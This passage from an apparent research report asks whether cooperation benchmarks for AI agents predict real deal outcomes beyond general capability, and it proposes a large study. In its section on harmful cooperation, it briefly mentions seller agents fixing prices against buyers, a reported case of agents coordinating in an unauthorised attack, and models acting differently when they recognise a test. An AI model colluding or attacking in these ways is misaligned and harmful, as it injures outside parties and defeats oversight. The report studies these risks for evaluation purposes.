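Ratings also respond weakly to real differences in results. The 6-point gap between GPT-4o and Llama in how much they helped people is about one extra right answer in 17 questions. Few users would notice that, especially if nobody told them which answers were right. Similarly, Haiku users in Project Deal didn't clearly notice that they got worse prices.

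A researcher can reduce these problems by asking for ratings twice, before and after people learn how the work turned out. If a partner's ratings drop sharply once people learn about the mistakes, charm probably inflated the first score. The researcher could also have people choose a partner for another task in which wrong answers cost them money, which gives them a reason to ignore flattery.

The researcher should then keep ratings and results as separate criteria and not average them. If a cooperation score predicts ratings but not results, after accounting for general capability, a firm that sells companionship might still want to use it, but an engineering firm probably shouldn't. An average would hide this difference, and its correlation with the score would depend on how much weight the researcher gave each criterion.

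## Why suitable outcomes are scarce, and a study that could supply them

No study so far can show whether a cooperation score predicts anything that general capability doesn't. The table compares the main cases against the five requirements. "Proxy" means the outcome came from a task that stands in for a real one, and the number of models is in brackets.

| Case | Outcome from outside the test | Outcome reflects cooperation | Model known | Enough independent models | Capability measured or held constant |
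|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information-sharing game | No | Partly | Yes | No (8) | Roughly |
| Paired mazes | No | Partly | Yes | Doubtful (32) | Partly |
| Economic games and team reports | Proxy | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful (41) | Partly |
| Negotiation competition | Proxy | Partly | Yes | No (1) | Yes |
| Magentic Marketplace | Proxy | Partly | Yes | No (9) | No |
| Project Deal | Yes | Mostly no | Yes | No (2) | No |
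| ERC-8004 and x402 records | Yes | No | No | Unknown | No |
| Theory-of-mind training | Proxy | Partly | Yes | No (2) | Partly |
| Exam questions with a human partner | Proxy | Partly | Yes | No (2) | Yes |

The studies with the most models have artificial outcomes, and the records of real activity don't show which model was used. Project Deal had real goods and known models, but it included only two models. Several practical obstacles cause this pattern, some easier to remove than others.

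### Private deals and short-lived models

The companies that run agents have the best data and good reasons to keep it private. To calculate joint surplus, a researcher needs the worst terms each side would have accepted. If a retailer published its limits, every supplier would know how much harder it could push. The retailer also couldn't release all of the information, because half of it belongs to the supplier.

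Companies could instead give their records to an independent body that publishes only aggregate statistics. A correlation across 40 models wouldn't reveal what any one company was willing to pay. But the companies would have to agree on what to record, and a company whose agents did badly would have little reason to join.

Models also go out of date quickly. Project Deal took place in December 2025, and by the time Anthropic published the results in April 2026, it was calling Opus 4.5 its "then-frontier model". Repeat business takes even longer to observe. If a firm signs one-year supply contracts and changes its agent's model every six months, it will have changed models twice by the time the contracts come up for renewal. A supplier that refuses to renew may be reacting to the model that made the deal or to a later one that handled the complaints.

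Researchers can avoid part of this problem by recording the benchmark scores before the deals start, in case the developer withdraws the model. Open-weight models are safer because anyone can keep a copy. The results will always describe older models, though, so a buyer has to assume the link between scores and outcomes holds for newer ones.

### One model, many possible agents

A firm that uses an agent to negotiate makes many choices besides which model to use. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* lists some of them: which messages the agent may exchange, whether the prompt tells it that later profits are worth less, and how patient it should be. The paper's main experiment kept these fixed. In a comparison of flagship models from three developers, Gemini as a buyer averaged 21.5 percentage points above the theoretical benchmark, compared with 15 for Qwen and 9.5 for GPT.

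Nobody holds these choices constant in ordinary deployment records. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. In the negotiation competition, prompts alone produced huge differences between agents running on the same model, but in Project Deal, aggressive instructions had no clear effect and the choice of model mattered more. Some changes also affect models differently. When Yadav and colleagues hid how many tasks the other agents had finished, some models became less inclined to treat the game as a competition, but some stronger ones lost useful information about the group's progress. Such a change can reverse a ranking, so a researcher can't correct for it by adding the same amount to every model's score.

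### Crediting a joint result

A deal has at least two parties, and a single result can't show how much each contributed. If models A and B create $10 of surplus together, A might have contributed $9 or $1.

Testing models with different partners helps separate their contributions. Suppose models A and B create $10 together, A and C create $14, and B and C create $12. If the contributions simply add up, A contributes $6, B $4 and C $8. But three results are only just enough to work out three contributions, so we can't also use them to check whether contributions add up. A and C might work unusually well together, for example. Four models have six possible pairings, which leaves two results to check the assumption, and the number of checks grows quickly with more models.

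Yadav et al. and Kumar et al. avoided the problem by running every agent in a group on the same model. This makes it clear which model to credit, but it measures only how well a model works with copies of itself.

### How many models a study needs

The number of models a study needs depends on how much the cooperation score adds. For one added predictor, a common approximation is:

N ≈ 7.85 × (1 − R²) / ΔR²

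R² is the share of variation that the two scores together account for, and ΔR² is the part that the cooperation score adds. The 7.85 comes from two conventions, testing at the 5% significance level and aiming for 80% of studies to find a significant result. The first requires a result at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The second requires the true effect to be 0.84 standard errors beyond that, and (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 7.85.

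The two invented examples from the opening section, in which capability alone accounted for 0.36 of the variation, give very different answers. When the cooperation score correlates 0.7 with capability, R² is about 0.373 and the gain about 0.0125, so the study needs roughly 395 models. When the correlation is 0.16, R² is about 0.53, the gain is about 0.17, and 22 models are enough. (With so few models the approximation is slightly too optimistic, and an exact calculation gives 25.)

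No one will find 395 independent models, but a gain so small that detecting it takes that many wouldn't help a buyer much anyway. Hunsley and Meyer's ideal for a second predictor corresponds to a gain of 0.09. If capability again accounts for 0.36 of the variance, detecting that gain takes about 48 models. With the eight models in the information game, a cooperation score would have to add about 0.32 to be detectable, which is half of what capability leaves unexplained.

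These numbers apply only if researchers measure each model's outcome accurately. If 30% of the variation between the models' average outcomes is due to luck, the study that needed 22 models needs 42. Observing more deals per model reduces the share due to luck, but the study would still need at least 22 models.

The models also have to be independent, and many aren't. Even models from different developers can be related, because some developers train theirs on the output of other developers' models. Kumar and colleagues group their 41 models, which come from nine developers, into 12 families, but they count Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and three generations of Qwen as separate families. If models in the same family shared half of the unexplained variation, which is a guess, 41 models in 12 equal families would provide about as much information as 19 independent ones. The smallest reliably detectable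 gain would then rise from 0.10 to 0.19.

Kumar and colleagues' own results show how unstable such estimates can be. Effort in the weakest-link game looked like the best predictor in their April analysis, but the October revision changed the result drastically:

| Weakest-link effort and... | 95% interval in April (34 models) | 95% interval in October (41 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.036 to 0.060 | 0.008 to 0.030 |
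| Quality | 0.060 to 0.122 | −0.065 to −0.013 |
| Completeness | 0.079 to 0.218 | −0.146 to −0.045 |

None of the pairs of intervals overlap, and two of the three effects changed sign. The revision also added a maths benchmark as a control and more than doubled the number of conditions, so the seven new models may not be the only cause. Still, realistic intervals should rarely be this far apart. In October, only the O-ring game's effect had the same sign for all three grades, and that game's score is hard to interpret as cooperation.

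### When cooperation does harm

Even with enough models, researchers would have to decide which kinds of cooperation they want a score to predict. Suppose two firms' agents sell a part that costs $50 to make. A hundred buyers each want one, and the most they would pay ranges evenly from $50 to $100.

| | Price | Parts sold | Sellers' gain | Buyers' gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sellers compete | $50 | 100 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
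| The sellers agree on a price | $75 | 50 | $1,250 | $625 | $1,875 |

To keep the price at $75, the sellers' agents have to trust each other and keep a promise that either could profit from breaking. A cooperation benchmark could easily reward this behaviour, even though the agreement costs the buyers $1,875 and destroys $625 of value. Agents can also cooperate against people outside the market. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had coordinated in an unauthorised attack the month before.

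The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, a call for research proposals, warns that many of the relevant abilities are dual-use. For example, an agent that can work out what its partner wants can use that ability to find a better deal for both or to exploit the partner. The foundation therefore favours measures that separate desirable uses from harmful ones. It also distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do.

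Researchers can't use statistics to decide which outcome is right. A firm may want an agent that gets low prices, its supplier would prefer one that shares the gains, and a regulator might care mostly about customers who weren't part of the deal. Adding up everyone's gains is a reasonable compromise, but it is a moral choice, because it treats a dollar for a large retailer as equal to a dollar for a struggling tenant. Researchers should publish each group's gains separately, so that readers who disagree about how much each group's gains matter can use the same data.

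### Agent properties and ability profiles

The foundation also doubts that more experiments with simple games would help. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* gives several reasons:

- Simple games are too far from real situations, and in complicated ones it's hard to separate cooperation from general reasoning.
- Small changes in wording affect what models do, and models have probably read about the famous games in training.
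- An agent may cooperate only because it isn't competent enough to pursue its own goals, which could reassure people falsely.
- Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test.

The objection about competence relies on a 2024 study and is probably the weakest today. In CoopEval, recent models nearly always defected in one-off games when told to maximise their own points, so they seem able to follow a selfish goal. The other objections still apply to most cooperation benchmarks.

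The foundation proposes studying particular properties of agents instead. Some studies would find out how a property affects what happens between agents, and others would measure how much of the property each agent has. For example, the foundation cites a simulation in which agents used shared resources more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everybody acted as they did. Its list of properties includes altruism, keeping commitments even when doing so is disadvantageous, judging whether others are trustworthy, and impartiality, which means not favouring some partners for irrelevant reasons. The list also includes deception and coercion, because it covers any property that affects outcomes, whether or not the property is desirable.

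With this approach, researchers can change one property of a single model, by prompting or further training, and see whether its deals improve. The comparison holds most of the model's general capability constant and doesn't require dozens of developers. In the theory-of-mind study, a similar change raised Llama's score on a story test by 20 points but didn't improve its conversations.

But the proposal doesn't remove the shortage of outcomes, because finding out how a property affects real deals still takes data on real deals. The list also has 27 properties, which is too many to test together in a study of 41 models. Even 27 columns of random numbers would on average account for about two-thirds of the variation in any outcome, so researchers would have to choose a few properties in advance. The foundation worries that earlier results could become useless if someone later finds that a key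 property was badly defined or missing. It suggests using simulated scenarios to check predictions based on the properties.

A rival approach is to predict how a model will do on new tasks from a broad profile of its abilities, without a separate cooperation score. Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* describes one such method, ADeLe, which rates each task from 0 to 5 on 18 scales. The scales cover abilities such as attention and reasoning, areas of knowledge, and other features such as how common the task is online. The researchers analysed 16,000 examples from 20 benchmarks and built profiles of 15 language models. A model's score on a scale is the level of difficulty at which it succeeds half the time.

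A system built on these ratings was about 88% accurate at predicting whether models such as GPT-4o would succeed, and it did better than older methods. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the models succeeded. If a model succeeds on 85% of tasks, always guessing "success" would be right 85% of the time. Predicting whether one model answers a question correctly is also a different problem from predicting how well two agents will work together.

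ADeLe covers some social ability, including working out what users are thinking. If its profiles predicted joint surplus as well as a cooperation benchmark did, a buyer wouldn't need the benchmark. But ability profiles may miss what a model tends to do. In the information game, o3 had the skill to do well but often withheld information, so an ability profile could easily overestimate how useful it would be to a team.

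The profiles could also improve the comparison between cooperation and capability. A researcher could use each model's profile to predict its success at the parts of a deal that an agent can do alone, and control for that one number. This would probably be a tougher and fairer comparison than controlling for MMLU-Pro scores. Adding all 18 scales to an analysis of 48 models would leave too little data to estimate anything well.

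### Team Players

A laboratory study of people provides a good template for the test. Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, wanted to know whether some people make their teams better by more than their own skill would explain. They proceeded as follows:

1. Each person worked alone on three kinds of task: memorising material, finding the highest value of a hidden function, and recognising patterns in shapes.
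2. The researchers randomly assigned people to teams of three, which did similar tasks together. Each person joined up to four teams.
3. They predicted each team's score from its members' solo scores.
4. They subtracted the prediction from the team's real score, and averaged these differences over all the teams a person had joined.

The average is the person's "team player index". Someone whose teams keep doing better than predicted, whoever else is in them, is probably doing something the solo tests didn't measure. Each team had one member with high solo skill, one with medium and one with low, so the teams were fairly even in skill.

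The final sample had 255 people and 343 teams. A person one standard deviation higher on the index raised a team's score by 0.13 standard deviations (p = 0.026), about 65% of the effect of being one standard deviation better at the task itself. The index hardly correlated with IQ (0.045) and had a small but significant correlation (0.156) with a test of judging emotions from photographs of eyes. Agreeable people were not clearly better team players, which is a reason to avoid choosing an AI agent for sounding friendly.

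Weidmann and Deming then tried to predict how 85 of the teams would do on a code-breaking task that they hadn't used to calculate the index. This is the part most like a test of incremental validity, and the results are much weaker. As planned in advance, they compared each team's average index with its score. The relationship was positive but not significant (p = 0.185). In an exploratory analysis, they combined the index with the emotion test into a measure of social skill:

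| Predictors of the code-breaking score | R² |
|---|---|
| Average IQ | 0.047 |
| Average IQ and social skill | 0.074 |

They conclude that social skill and IQ contribute independently. The gain of 0.027 is consistent with this, but the coefficient for social skill was 0.171 with a standard error of 0.110, so the gain could also be due to chance. By the formula above, detecting a gain this small would take about 270 teams. The study provides stronger evidence that team players exist than that a separate test can identify them in advance.

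In *What Drives Team Success?*, Elbert, Kosse and colleagues (2025) later found the same effect in a much larger dataset. They used records of the online strategy game Age of Empires 2, in which a matchmaking system puts players into temporary teams. Ratings from one-on-one matches helped provide the solo baseline. They identified team players in one set of matches, tested the effect in another, and found the effect there too. It was stronger in larger teams and among people who had played together before.

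Unlike the agent registries, the game's records are suitable, because each player has a lasting identity, a solo rating, partners chosen largely by a computer, and clear results. But the system balances teams by their members' team-match ratings, so a good team player tends to meet stronger opponents. Win rates alone would therefore understate the effect. A marketplace that matched agents by reputation would have the same problem.

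### A study of AI models

A similar study of AI models would have fewer participants than *Team Players* but many more pairings for each. A sensible target is 48 models, enough to detect a gain of 0.09, with no more than two from the same family. If there are too few developers for this, researchers could repeat the study each year with new model families and combine the results.

Before any trading, the researchers would record each model's general capability and its score on one main cooperation benchmark. They should name that benchmark publicly in advance, because if they tried six useless scores, each with a 5% chance of looking significant, there would be about a 26% chance that at least one did.

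All the agents would use the same software and the same few sets of instructions, for example one neutral, one ruthless and one cooperative. If a benchmark predicted outcomes under only one of these sets, a buyer would need to know which one.

The agents would then arrange real services for people, such as translations or bicycle repairs. These deals set a date and a level of service as well as a price, so a good agreement can help both sides. For the solo baseline, one model would get both sides' private information and write the best contract it could.

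Project Deal couldn't measure joint surplus because nobody knew the most that buyers would have paid. Economists have a standard way to get buyers to state this limit honestly. Each buyer states a limit, and in a few randomly chosen cases a computer draws a price at random instead of letting the agents negotiate. The buyer must buy if the price is below the limit and can't buy if it is above. Buyers do best to state their true limit, because they may miss a good deal if they state a lower one and may have to overpay if they state a higher one. The researchers could do the same with sellers, and could ask for separate limits for different dates and levels of service.

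Every model would deal with every other, once as buyer and once as seller, with principals assigned at random. For 48 models, that makes 2,256 deals, or 94 per model. Vaccaro and colleagues found that 100 to 200 negotiations per agent were typically enough to identify consistent winners, so two full rounds, with 188 deals per model, would be a reasonable minimum. Real people vary more than the competition's fixed exercises did, so more rounds may be necessary. At Project Deal's average price of about $20, two rounds would involve roughly $90,000 of trade.

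The main outcome would be the joint surplus after delivery, as a share of the most that the two sides could have achieved. The second would be repeat dealing. Some weeks later, each principal would choose an earlier partner for another real deal, knowing the partner's agent only by a code. The researchers would keep every model unchanged until then and would have to pay people to come back. Only 52 of Project Deal's 69 participants finished its survey, and *Team Players* lost about 40% of the people who completed its solo tests.

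The study could also record how the agents bargained. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, the language models accepted most offers, the statistical model often rejected them, and people made concessions out of fairness, although the totals could be similar. A few of the markets should give two sellers the chance to fix prices, and the result should include the buyers' losses.

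The analysis would first check whether the models still differ after accounting for their solo results. If every model's deals turn out about as well as its solo contracts predict, a cooperation score has nothing left to predict, and a buyer can choose by capability and price.

If the models do differ, the researchers would predict each model family's outcomes using data from all the other families, first with general capability alone and then with the cooperation score added. If the 95% interval for the improvement in prediction lay entirely below 0.09, that would count against the benchmark. An estimate near zero with an interval that reached 0.30 would be inconclusive. The benchmark would also fail if it improved predictions of the solo contracts as much as predictions of the deals.

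One such failure would count against only that benchmark. But if several benchmarks failed on the same data while principals kept returning to agents built on the same few models, it would be hard to justify using any of those benchmarks to choose an agent.
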